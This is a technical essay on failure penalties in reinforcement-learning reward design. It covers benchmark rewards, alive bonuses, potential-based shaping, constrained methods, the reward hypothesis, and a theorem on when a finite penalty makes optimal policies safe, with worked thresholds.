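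The two penalties were already roughly equal in total. If the system received the smaller one at every step, and $\gamma$ was 0.9 as in Anderson's experiments, a pole that never left the region would lose $0.1/(1 - 0.9) = 1$ in total, as much as an immediate failure. If the smaller penalty were doubled, dropping the pole at once would score better than balancing it upright forever. The system could still balance the pole at a slight angle instead, but that is harder to learn.

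Selfridge and colleagues suggested giving robots an ordered set of purposes instead of one. The robot would first avoid failure, then keep the pole near vertical, then keep it still, and finally do all this with as little work as possible. This resembles the predictive controller of Falsone and colleagues, which minimizes violations before cost. A single reward produces such an order only if the weight on each purpose is large enough to outweigh everything after it.

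By 1989, Barto and colleagues were treating pole balancing as a decision problem with a payoff at every step, which made the failure signal a special case. They explained the critic as a method for predicting the discounted sum of any payoffs, so designers could add other rewards without changing the learning method. Anderson had already given an example, a reward of 1 whenever the pole is close to vertical. With $\gamma = 0.9$, keeping the pole there earns a discounted total of up to 10, so a fall can lose ten times as much future reward as the $-1$ penalty subtracts.

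When there are other rewards, a penalty is large or small only relative to them. The car 45 m from the obstacle loses 738 in reward if it brakes as gently as it safely can. If it coasts into the obstacle, it loses about $0.79p$, where $p$ is the penalty, so coasting is the better choice unless $p$ exceeds about 930.

### The cliff-walking grid

The field's standard textbook has a small example, detailed in the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking* documentation, that combines a failure penalty with a reward for speed. A walker crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, one square at a time, from the bottom left corner to the goal at the bottom right. The ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. Each move scores $-1$, except that a move onto the cliff scores $-100$ and returns the walker to the start. The attempt ends only at the goal, and the rewards are not discounted.

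The shortest safe route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 moves and scores $-13$. A route along the top row, as far from the cliff as possible, takes 17 moves and scores $-17$. The best policy therefore runs beside the cliff, and raising the penalty to a million would not change it.

The penalty could also be far smaller. A fall only returns the walker to the start, so it never brings the goal closer, and any penalty above zero would make the 13-move route the best. If a fall scored 0, however, the walker could step off the cliff forever without losing a point, which would beat any route to the goal. Setting the penalty at 100 does affect programs that sometimes move at random, because they lose points for accidental falls.

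Any penalty above zero is enough here because the walker has to restart after a fall. If a fall ended the attempt instead, with the same map and the same cost per move, a walker that stepped off the cliff on its first move would score $-p$ and avoid the cost of the journey. The penalty would then have to be above 13 to keep jumping from being the best policy.

### Landers and walkers

Later benchmarks reward several things at once. In Lunar Lander, a program fires the engines of a small spacecraft to land it on a pad. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation lists $-100$ points for a crash and $+100$ for a safe landing. The environment also subtracts 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires and 0.03 for each frame in which a side engine fires, and adds 10 points for each leg touching the ground. The reward also depends on the craft's distance from the pad, its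 speed and its tilt. The older Gym Library's *Lunar Lander* documentation puts the reward for descending to the pad and coming to rest at about 100 to 140 points.

The crash penalty is about as large as the reward for a good descent. A craft that approaches well but crashes at the last moment scores at most 40 before fuel use is subtracted, against 200 to 240 for one that lands. Crashing and doing nothing useful are closer in score. Without discounting, 333 frames of hovering with the main engine on lose as many points as a crash. With $\gamma = 0.99$, hovering forever loses at most $0.3/0.01 = 30$ points, so it is always better than crashing now. Whether a program that can't yet land should prefer to hover or crash may therefore depend on the discount factor.

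One version of the documentation describes the $-100$ as an additional reward, while newer wording from the Farama Foundation specifies that it replaces the reward for the final step. The difference is small here, because one step rarely earns much, but it could matter in a task with large rewards per step. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* documentation describes a variant for research on multiple objectives that splits the reward into four parts: the result of the landing, the descent, and the fuel for each of the two types of engine. The first part includes both the crash penalty and the landing bonus, so a researcher who gives it more weight to discourage crashes also increases the reward for landing.

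The Farama Foundation's documentation for *Bipedal Walker*, a simulated walking robot, specifies an explicit penalty for falling. The robot earns a total of just over 300 points for walking to the far end of the course, loses a small number for using its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. Standing still is safe and scores about 0, while covering half the course and then falling scores about 50, so the robot that falls ranks above the one that never moved. A fall also forfeits the points the robot could have earned on the rest of the course. At the start, those 300 points exceed the 100-point penalty, but near the end the penalty makes up nearly all of the loss.

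Walker2d, by contrast, uses early termination. According to Farama Foundation documentation, it adds another set of legs to the one-legged hopping robot from Hopper, an older benchmark. A run ends after 1,000 steps or as soon as the robot is "unhealthy", which in practice means that its body has dropped or tilted too far. The documentation lists a weight of 1 on forward movement and 0.001 on the control penalty, plus an adjustable reward for staying healthy. Users can turn off early termination so that a run continues after a fall. A fallen robot can't make much progress, but it can still collect any reward from the other terms.

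Pole balancing has also moved away from penalizing failure. In the standard version of Cart Pole, the program now receives $+1$ for every step, including the one on which the pole falls, up to a limit of 500 steps. The old penalty of $-1$ for failure is available only as an option.

### Four ways to make failure costly

These reward designs fall into four types, which often appear in combination. In the table, the system fails at step $T$.

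| Design | Effect on the return | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-off penalty $p$ | Subtracts $p\gamma^T$ | The 1983 pole-balancer, Bipedal Walker |
| Cost $c$ per step of violation, for $k$ steps | Subtracts $c\gamma^T(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ | The near-vertical region in the 1985 experiment |
| Termination alone | Removes all rewards from step $T$ onward | Walker2d without its reward for staying healthy |
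| Bonus $b$ per step until failure | Adds $b(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ | Cart Pole today |

A per-step penalty suits violations from which the system can recover, such as a drone crossing a position limit. Unlike a one-off penalty, it grows with the length of the violation. With a penalty of $c = 1$ per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted penalty is 9.6 for ten steps of violation and 100 for a permanent violation. But the penalty for a short violation is small, so a drone may cut a corner through a forbidden area if the shortcut saves enough time.

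The bonus for staying alive looks quite different from a penalty, since the system never loses anything. Adding up the bonuses for steps 0 to $T-1$ gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} b\,\gamma^t = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \frac{b}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^T.$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The second is a failure penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker have explicit penalties of the same size. A designer who adds an alive bonus is therefore also setting a failure penalty, whether or not they realize it.

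The size of this hidden penalty depends on the discount factor. A bonus of 1 is equivalent to a penalty of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Raising $\gamma$ to make a program plan further ahead therefore also raises the hidden penalty, but leaves an explicit penalty of 100 unchanged.

An alive bonus and a failure penalty can also add up. The safety filter of Eisele and colleagues trains with an alive bonus of 1 and a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its total penalty at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 200 rather than 100. The larger penalty doesn't change the best policy, because the filter has no other reward to trade off against it.

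The equivalence holds only if failure is the one event that stops the bonus. Suppose the car gets 1 point for parking, which ends the attempt, plus a bonus $b$ for every step until then. With $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting forever just outside the bay earns $100b$. If $b$ is more than 0.01, waiting earns more than parking, and the best policy never parks. A penalty for collisions has no such side effect. To get the same result with a bonus, the designer would have to keep giving it after the car has parked, or add the remaining $b/(1-\gamma)$ all at once on arrival.

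Time limits also affect how much a failure lowers the return. In Cart Pole with a 500-step limit and no discounting, an episode in which the pole falls at step $T$ loses $500 - T$ points. A fall after 100 steps loses 400 points, but a fall after 490 loses only 10, although the failure is the same.

### When ending the run rewards failure

Termination alone penalizes failure only if the remaining steps would bring positive reward overall. If they would bring negative rewards, the system avoids those by failing early.

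Suppose each step costs $c$, as it does when the designer wants to save time or energy, and a failure at step $T$ ends the run with a penalty $p$. The return is

$$-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^T = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \left(\frac{c}{1-\gamma} - p\right)\gamma^T.$$

If $p$ is less than $c/(1-\gamma)$, the bracket is positive and the return is highest when $T$ is as small as possible, so the system does best to fail at once. The step cost acts as a negative alive bonus. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, ending the run avoids 100 points of discounted step costs, so failure would still be the better choice with a penalty of 50.

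This formula applies to tasks that only failure can end. If success also ends the run, the system can stop losing points at each step by succeeding, so a smaller penalty is usually enough. For this reason, a penalty of 13 removes the advantage of jumping off the cliff in the version where a fall ends the attempt. The parking car that loses a point per second has a similar but weaker incentive to crash, because crashing shortens its run by three quarters of a second.

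A program can run into this problem during training even if the best policy has a positive reward at every step. A walking robot that hasn't yet learned to move forward uses effort without earning any reward. If it loses 0.2 per step and a fall ends the run without a penalty, falling immediately avoids losing up to 20 points at $\gamma = 0.99$. Falling sooner is then an improvement over the other behaviours the program has tried. Bipedal Walker's penalty of 100 is more than enough to prevent this. An alive bonus above 0.2 would also prevent it, because it gives even unproductive steps a positive reward.

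An alive bonus of exactly $c$ cancels the step cost, so any positive penalty then makes a later failure better than an earlier one. In cliff walking or parking, though, the bonus would also remove the incentive to finish quickly, which the step cost was meant to provide.

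## Why the penalty was treated as a heuristic

A designer who subtracts a failure penalty from a task reward would like to know in advance whether the policy with the best penalized score avoids failure whenever failure is avoidable, and whether it is still the best of the safe policies for the original task. Massiani and colleagues described both questions as open in 2021. Engineers had often just treated the penalty as a heuristic. They had also used its size to set how much risk a controller would take, or tuned it to get behaviour that was safe without being too cautious.

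The first version of that paper describes safety and optimality as objectives "often seen as" conflicting, which leaves open whether they really conflict. The later journal version calls them "sometimes conflicting", which fits the case of the car that has to give up 738 points of return to stop before the obstacle.

If the dynamics are deterministic and the designer penalizes only failure itself, a yes to the first question implies a yes to the second. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so it doesn't change their returns or their order. This implication no longer holds if the penalty also applies to safe behaviour. For example, a car that loses points whenever it is within 10 m of the obstacle may never crash but still stop too early for a task that requires it to go closer.

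### What existing theory covered

Reachability analysis and control barrier functions address only safety. Finding the best policy for the task is a separate problem, which Massiani and colleagues consider equally hard. Classical results on exact penalties relate a penalized problem to a constrained one, but they mostly concern penalties that grow with the size of the violation.

The closest theory concerned constrained Markov decision processes, which cap an expected cost. With a suitable penalty weight, at least one optimal policy for the penalized problem also solves the constrained problem, but other policies with the same penalized score may exceed the limit. The solutions also generally involve random choices, which an ordinary problem with a single reward never requires. Massiani and colleagues took this as a hint that penalties could not replace constraints in general, although a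 limit of exactly zero risk turned out to be an exception.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Adding a penalty is also a form of *reward shaping*, which usually means adding small rewards for progress so that a program learns faster. Shaping can backfire, as it did in a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point.

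In Klassen's simplified version, each move costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move toward the goal earns 3 extra. A move forward and a move back together earn $2 - 1 = 1$ point. Without discounting, another round trip always adds a point, so the bicycle earns the most by going back and forth forever instead of reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns every state $x$ a number $\Phi(x)$, its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each step

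$$F(x_t, x_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t).$$

The same policies are optimal with or without the added term. In the bicycle example, $\Phi$ could rise by 3 with each move toward the goal. Moving back subtracts those 3 points, and the round trip loses 2 points overall.

The theorem holds because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\right] = -\Phi(x_0).$$

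The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Anderson's 1987 formula for judging each push of the cart has the same form as the shaping reward, with the critic's prediction in place of the potential $\Phi$. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value function, because the best achievable shaped return is then zero from every state and learning becomes easy. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* cite a 2003 result by Wiewiora that a program gets the same advantages by adding the potential to its initial estimates of each action's value.

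### Why a failure penalty falls outside the theorem

A machine that is either running or broken, adapted from an example by Massiani and colleagues, shows the difference. While the machine is running, the controller can carry on, for a reward of 0, or overload it, for a reward of 1. Overloading breaks the machine permanently, and a broken machine earns no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a failure penalty $p$, carrying on forever scores 0 and overloading at once scores $1 - 0.9p$. Overloading is therefore optimal without a penalty, but carrying on is optimal if $p$ is above about 1.11. The penalty has changed the optimal policy, which no potential-based term can do.

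Writing the penalty as a potential cancels it. Let $p = 10$. The added term must be zero while the machine runs, so $0.9\,\Phi(\text{running}) - \Phi(\text{running}) = 0$, which makes the potential of the running state 0. Breaking the machine must subtract 9 points, which is a penalty of 10 discounted by one step, so the potential of the broken state is $-10$. But the formula then adds $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ point for every step that the machine stays broken. Discounted, these points add up to $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, which cancels the whole penalty, so a failure penalty works only because the designer leaves them out.

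Under the second half of Ng and colleagues' theorem, any addition to the reward that does not come from a potential may make the best policy worse for the original task, unless one assumes more about the system. The theorem shows only that this can happen in some system, so a particular task may be unaffected. The lecture notes add that the proof makes a particular assumption about the dynamics, and that later work by Jenner and colleagues needed a weaker one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. In the example of the car that parks 10 m short of the obstacle, the best policy never involves a collision, so a collision penalty of any size leaves that policy optimal, even though the penalty does not come from a potential.

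The theorem also compares the new reward with the original *unconstrained* task. A designer who adds a failure penalty usually suspects that the best policy for that task is unsafe and wants to change it. The order of the safe policies should stay the same, but the theorem does not address this. It is still useful alongside a penalty, because a fixed penalty gives a search little direction and the designer can add some with a potential that falls as the car approaches the edge of the viability kernel. If the run ends at a failure, the potential there should be zero; otherwise the shaping adds its own penalty or bonus.

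### How two surveys classified penalties

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separated methods that change what the program optimizes from methods that change how it explores. The first group includes a "constrained criterion" and a "risk-sensitive criterion". They placed penalties on failure under the second, in the form

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi(R) - \beta\,\omega,$$

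where $R$ is the return, $\omega$ is a measure of risk and $\beta$ sets how much risk matters. In work by Geibel and Wysotzki from 2005, $\omega$ is the probability of ending in an error state. With this classification, the weight $\beta$ expresses an attitude to risk, and nothing suggests that a large enough value might amount to a prohibition.

García and Fernández had three objections to building risk into the values that a program learns: the policy may become too pessimistic, an event that is fatal in the short term may still have a high long-term value, and the learned values no longer show how good each action is for the task. They also noted that learning the probability of an error state requires visiting error states repeatedly, which for a helicopter means many crashes. They criticized constraints too. A designer has to choose a threshold, which can easily be too strict or too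 lax, and the constrained methods they reviewed did not prevent fatal events in the short term. Most of those methods limited the return or its variance, which García and Fernández considered a poor description of danger in most risky tasks.

The survey by Brunke and colleagues puts penalties at the lowest of its three levels of safety, which carries no guarantee. Most reinforcement learning methods for safety are at this level, and they usually start without a model of the robot or knowledge of the constraints. The survey links guarantees to prior knowledge because a guarantee can only come from assumptions made in stating the problem.

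The level describes what a method guarantees, and a method can achieve more than that. The room heater with a penalty weight of 6 formally has a soft constraint, but it keeps the room from getting too cold whenever it can. Neither survey's classification shows whether a failure penalty could likewise prevent every avoidable failure.

### Why people used penalties anyway

Massiani and colleagues write that designers commonly drop the constraint and penalize failure instead because constrained control problems are difficult. They add that the viability kernel is rarely known accurately. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) write in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* that engineers can sometimes derive constraints from the equations of physics, but that this is often cumbersome and possibly imprecise because it depends on an accurate model.

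The specialized algorithms were also hard to use. Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) uses a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the policy network, so a network with 10,000 parameters needs a matrix with 100 million entries. The method uses an approximation to avoid inverting this matrix directly. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) reports that the method's approximations often produce updates that break the constraint and require extra steps to recover. Other methods adjust the policy and the constraint's weight at different speeds, which are hard to tune.

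There are other likely reasons, though they are inferences about people's motives. A penalty needs no model of the dynamics, and it works with a standard reinforcement learning program unchanged because the program already accepts one number per step as feedback. Popular test problems such as Lunar Lander already include a penalty, so many users never had to decide on one.

Penalties also seemed to work. García and Fernández discuss a 2009 helicopter control contest in which a crash brought a large negative reward and the program with the highest total reward won. They reason that the winner must also have been good at avoiding crashes. This is modest evidence for the penalty, because the winning program also started with networks that imitated error-free teachers. In later drone experiments, a well-chosen penalty came close to a safety filter in final performance. These results also support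 penalties, but they cannot explain the practice because it began decades earlier.

The size of the penalty was hard to choose. Pham and colleagues write that reward design relies on intuition, experience, and trial and error, and they call it ineffective and costly because testing each candidate reward means training a policy with it. In their experience, a low collision penalty can lead to reckless movement, while a high one can discourage exploration. Discouraged exploration is a problem with learning, and it can occur even when the best policy for the penalized reward is exactly what the designer wants.

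### The case for explicit constraints

Zhang, Vuong and Ross propose taking safety out of the reward. They think some aspects of behaviour, such as those the designer considers unsafe, are "best captured through constraints", though they treat this more as a premise than a conclusion. The designer sets a limit $b$ on the expected total cost, where the cost might be 1 for each collision, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return within that limit.

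Their method updates the current policy $\pi_k$ by making each action more or less likely, in proportion to

$$\pi_k(u \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,u) - \nu A_C(x,u)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $A$ is how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average, $A_C$ is how much its cost exceeds the average, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the policy favours good actions. The weight $\nu$ rises when the current policy's cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. With a limit of 10, a current cost of 30 and a step size of 0.01, $\nu$ rises by 0.2.

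The constrained method also contains a penalty, so the practical disagreement is about who sets its size. The designer can choose how many points to deduct for a collision and find out afterwards how many collisions result, or set a limit on collisions and let the algorithm search for the deduction. The limit is usually easier to justify to someone else. But it applies only to the expected total, so it is weaker than a ban on failure, and the policy can exceed it during training. The theoretical bound on the excess contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

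Pham and colleagues also favour constraints, but their program learns them. It collects examples of actions after which failure is inevitable and actions after which it can still recover. A neural network learns to separate the two and then serves as a safety filter. This removes the need for a model, but the program has to produce failures to learn from, and the learned boundary may be wrong.

### The reward hypothesis

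The opposing view draws on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the conjecture that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. If that is right, some reward expresses "do the task well and never crash", and a designer who fails to get safe behaviour has not found it yet.

In one sense the hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a designer can express the goal of following a particular deterministic policy with a reward of $+1$ for each action that matches the policy and $-1$ for each that does not. But to use this reward, the designer would already need to know the safe and optimal policy.

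*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories of the system and gambles between them. It proves that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Two axioms require that the preferences cover every pair of options and contain no cycles, and the other three matter for safety.

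Suppose someone prefers a fast trip to a slow one and a slow trip to a crash. *Continuity* requires that there be some chance of a crash at which a gamble between the fast trip and the crash is exactly as good as the slow trip. If the fast trip is worth 10 points, the slow one 9 and a crash $-p$, this break-even chance is $1/(10+p)$, which is 1% for $p = 90$ and one in a million for $p = 999{,}990$. It is above zero for every finite $p$, so a designer who would not accept any chance of a crash to save time has a preference that no finite penalty can express. In a deterministic system, though, each policy leads to one outcome with certainty, so such gambles do not arise and a finite penalty may be enough.

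*Independence* requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. A limit on risk violates this. Suppose a designer accepts any plan with at most a 5% chance of failure and, among those, prefers the fastest. The designer then prefers a fast plan with a 4% risk to a slow one with no risk. Suppose also that a coin toss decides whether the car follows the chosen plan or a third plan with a 10% risk. The overall risk is 7% with the fast plan and 5% with the slow one, so the designer must switch to the slow one. No reward function can reproduce this switch, because the third plan adds the same amount to both expected scores.

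The fifth axiom concerns time, and it fails when how an event should be judged depends on what happened before. For example, a rule might allow one near miss per trip but not two. If the system's observations don't include the number of near misses so far, a reward based on the latest step treats the second like the first. Adding the count to the observations solves the problem. A crash that ends the trip doesn't need a count because it can happen only once.

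Some goals are impossible to express for a different reason. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and colleagues (2021) found rankings of policies that no such reward can produce. For example, a car passing through two tunnels might be required to keep to the same side in both. The return adds one amount for the side chosen in each tunnel, so the scores of left-left and right-right have the same total as those of left-right and right-left. The two consistent policies therefore cannot both beat the two inconsistent ones. Again, a record of the side the car chose first would help.

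*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to the hypothesis more generally, because a single reward rules out goals that a person cannot compare or measure on a common scale. The paper recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. Someone who believes that no number of saved minutes is equivalent to an injury would object on these grounds to any failure penalty, even one that produced perfectly safe behaviour.

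The formal results therefore support each side on a different kind of requirement. A cap on the probability of failure violates independence, so it needs a constraint or something equivalent. A ban on failure in a deterministic system does not, so a reward can express it, but the designer still has to find the reward's value. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward from a person's preferences, but those preferences must satisfy all five axioms, so the person must have a definite view of what chance of a crash is worth accepting to arrive sooner.

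## When a finite penalty is enough

In the version of cliff walking where a fall ends the attempt, the penalty has to exceed 13. For the car 45 m from its obstacle, it has to exceed about 930. Each number comes from comparing a safe policy with an unsafe one in one task, from one starting point. *Safe Value Functions* proves more generally that, under four conditions, some finite penalty is large enough for every starting point in the viability kernel, and so is any larger penalty.

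### The theorem and its conditions

Massiani and colleagues call the value function of a penalized problem *safe* if every optimal policy for that problem stays in the viability kernel and achieves the highest return possible for a safe policy. The definition covers every optimal policy because there may be several, and a learning program could settle on any of them.

The theorem states that there is a threshold $p^*$ such that the value function is safe for every penalty $p > p^*$. It assumes that

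- the dynamics are deterministic;
- the rewards are bounded, and discounting keeps every return finite;
- a single number $T_f$ bounds the time to failure from every unviable state;
- an optimal policy exists, and the controller follows it exactly.

The threshold exists whether or not the designer knows the kernel or the dynamics, but calculating it requires that knowledge. The main version of the theorem also assumes that failure ends the process. If the system can continue after failing, the threshold rises by enough to cancel any reward it could still collect, which discounting keeps finite.

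### Why the threshold is finite

From an unviable state, every policy fails within $T_f$ steps, so the discounted penalty is at least $p\gamma^{T_f}$. Let $R$ be the highest reward available in any unviable state, or zero if they are all negative. Then for every unviable $x$,

$$V_p(x) \;\leq\; R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; p\,\gamma^{T_f}.$$

The first term is the most reward the system could collect up to and including the step on which it fails. It doesn't depend on $p$, while the second term grows in proportion to $p$. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T_f = 10$, the first term is 10.5, and a penalty of 100 brings the value of every unviable state below $-79$.

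Inside the kernel, safe policies exist and never incur the penalty, so the value there is at least $V(x)$, the best return of any safe policy, no matter how large $p$ is.

Now consider a system in the kernel that could take an action leading out of it. Let $r_{\text{out}}$ be the highest reward for any step that ends outside the kernel and $r_{\text{in}}$ the lowest for any step that stays inside. Leaving scores less than staying, from every state, if

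$$r_{\text{out}} + \gamma \sup_{\text{unviable}} V_p \;<\; r_{\text{in}} + \gamma \inf_{\text{kernel}} V.$$

As $p$ grows, the left side falls without limit while the right side stays fixed, so the inequality holds from some finite penalty onward. Once it does, an optimal policy never leaves the kernel, and because the penalty doesn't change how the safe policies rank, that policy also solves the constrained problem. Massiani and colleagues call the inequality a *zeroth-order condition* because it compares values rather than slopes.

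A policy can't get around the penalty by staying in the kernel longer before it leaves. At $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting 1,000 steps shrinks the penalty to less than a twenty-thousandth of its size, but the gain from leaving shrinks by the same factor, so their relative size doesn't change. Only a delay between leaving the kernel and failing helps, and $T_f$ limits that delay. In Burke's terms the problem is calm, and the failure penalty is an exact penalty, as Massiani and colleagues put it in their 2025 paper. Constrained reinforcement learning offers no such guarantee in general. According to *CSPO* (2026), a finite weight gives exact equivalence only for particular penalty functions and under additional regularity conditions.

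A weaker argument still works without a bound on the time to failure. Raising the penalty never raises any state's value, so the values approach a limit as the penalty goes to infinity. *The Weakest Link* (2026) uses this argument for language models that must keep their reasoning within a cost budget, assuming only that some policy respects the budget and has a finite return. The argument doesn't show that any finite penalty reaches the limit.

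### Why a larger penalty does no harm in theory

Once the optimal policies are safe, they never incur the penalty, so raising it from just above $p^*$ to a million leaves the value of every state in the kernel unchanged. By contrast, each increase in the weight on energy use shifts the compromise a little further, because a robot can't move without using energy, even if it never falls.

Values outside the kernel keep falling as the penalty grows, and a larger penalty may make a car that is bound to crash brake harder. The theorem does not cover whether the car should brake harder, because the constrained problem has no solution from an unviable state.

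### How large the threshold is

Solving the inequality for $p$ gives

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\, R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - \inf_{\text{kernel}} V \,\right].$$

The bracket is an upper limit on what the system could gain by failing: the rewards on the way to failure, the difference in reward on the step that leaves the kernel, and the escape from the worst return a safe policy might have to accept. The factor in front compensates for the discounting of the penalty. In continuous time, with the weight $e^{-t/\tau}$, the formula is shorter:

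$$p^* = \left( R\tau - \inf_{\text{kernel}} V \right) e^{T_f/\tau} - R\tau.$$

For the car with the reward $-u^2$, a top speed of 20 m/s and time steps of 0.1 s, the longest time to failure is 25 steps. The worst state in the kernel is at its edge at top speed. From there, the car has to brake fully until it stops, which gives a return of $-1{,}422$. The formula gives a threshold of about 1,910.

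This is sufficient but not necessary, because it combines the worst cases of all the terms, which never occur together in one state. Comparing the policies directly shows that about 1,640 is enough for the whole kernel. The 930 calculated earlier was enough only from 45 m. With a penalty of 1,000, a car that starts 45 m away stops in time, but one that starts at the edge of the kernel loses 869 points by coasting into the obstacle and 1,422 by braking, so its best policy is to crash. A designer who tunes the penalty by testing a few starting points away from the edge could easily miss this.

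### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the continuous formula with a small robot on a shelf of length $L$. The robot can drive in either direction at speed $v$ or stand still. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it loses nothing. If it drives off the near end, it falls for a time $T_f$, gaining 1 point per unit of time, and breaks when it hits the ground. The reward is badly designed on purpose, to make failing attractive.

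The choice is hardest at the near end. Driving to the far end takes $L/v$ and scores $-\tau(1 - e^{-L/(v\tau)})$. Falling scores $\tau(1 - e^{-T_f/\tau}) - p\,e^{-T_f/\tau}$. Falling is the worse choice if $p$ exceeds

$$p^* = \tau\left(2 - e^{-L/(v\tau)}\right)e^{T_f/\tau} - \tau.$$

The general formula gives the same threshold, so the formula is exact in this case. With $L = 1$, $v = 0.2$ and $\tau = 1$, the threshold is about 4.4 for a fall that takes 1 unit of time, about 39 for one that takes 3, and about 44,000 for one that takes 10, although the most the robot could gain by falling in that last case is less than 2 points.

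Nearly all of that penalty makes up for discounting. What counts is the ratio $T_f/\tau$, which compares how long failure takes with how far ahead the controller's score looks:

| Time constant $\tau$ | Threshold, fall of 1 unit | Threshold, fall of 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59 | 1.3 million |
| 1 | 4.4 | 39 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 8.8 |

A longer time constant lowers the threshold considerably when the fall is slow, but not indefinitely. For the shorter fall, the threshold reaches a minimum of about 4.2 when $\tau$ is near 1.5, then rises toward 6 as $\tau$ increases, because the robot gives more weight to the 5 points it loses by crossing the shelf. The time constant is also part of the task, so changing it to make the penalty work may change which safe policy is best.

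A better remedy for a slow failure is to penalize it earlier. Suppose a sensor detects when the robot drives over the edge, and the penalty applies then instead of on impact. For the three-unit fall, a penalty of about 1.9 is enough, which is the old threshold of 39 divided by $e^3$, even if the robot still collects its points on the way down. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one unviable state leads to another, the designer should penalize the first. Walker2d's early termination has this advantage.

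The early sign has to be reliable, though. The exact requirement, from Massiani and colleagues (2025), is that a policy starting in the kernel must incur the cost at some point if it is unsafe and never incur it if it is safe. A penalty for coming within 10 cm of the shelf's edge would not qualify, because a robot can come that close and then drive away.

### Three rewards for a satellite

The shelf has one dimension and a solution on paper. To see how the design of the reward affects the threshold in a less obvious case, Massiani and colleagues simulated a system that loosely resembles a satellite. Its state is its distance $x_1$ from a planet and its radial speed $x_2$, and a thruster pushes it inward or outward with a strength $u$ of at most 1:

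$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -\frac{10}{x_1^2} + 0.01\,x_1 + u.$$

The satellite fails if it comes within a distance of 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact. It must settle at a distance of 10, where gravity and the centrifugal effect cancel. The value function was computed for three rewards on a 401 by 301 grid of states, with one-second time steps and a discount factor of 0.6.

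| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at rest at distance 10, and 0 elsewhere | any above 0 |
| 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, at any speed | 111 |
| $-u^2$, and a further $-1$ when the radial speed is 2 or more | 136 |

A satellite earns the first reward only by settling at the target. One that is going to fail can never do so, while one in the kernel always can, so this satellite doesn't strictly need a penalty. If the target were out of reach from part of the kernel, failing and surviving would both score 0 there, and any positive penalty would break the tie. The simulation used a penalty of 1.

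The second reward is simpler but ignores speed, so a satellite moving past the target too fast to stop collects reward before it fails. With a penalty of 1, some of the states where this happens still have a higher value than states in the kernel.

The third reward discourages high speeds and wasteful use of the thruster. A satellite in a difficult but viable state must keep losing points for some time, and the worst such state has a value of about $-4.5$. Failure ends these losses, so the penalty must bring the value of failing below $-4.5$, even after discounting.

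Both thresholds are around a hundred times the size of the rewards, largely because of the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.6$, a penalty ten steps away counts for 0.6% of its size, so 111 points shrink to about 0.7. Few designers would choose so short a horizon for a real task, so these thresholds are not a general guide to penalty size, though the difference between the first reward and the other two does carry over.

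### Rules for designing rewards

The formula for $p^*$ accounts for all three cases. Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise the threshold, and Massiani and colleagues call them benign. If a reward function contains only benign rewards, any penalty above zero is enough. Positive rewards outside the kernel raise the threshold because they increase the reward the system can collect before it fails. Negative rewards inside the kernel raise it because they lower the return from surviving.

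Designers rarely know the whole kernel, but they often know enough to apply this. It is safer to reward a car for having stopped in the bay than for being near it, since a car can be near the bay at a speed that makes a collision certain. Penalties for effort, time or discomfort apply mostly to safe behaviour, so adding one is a reason to recheck the failure penalty.

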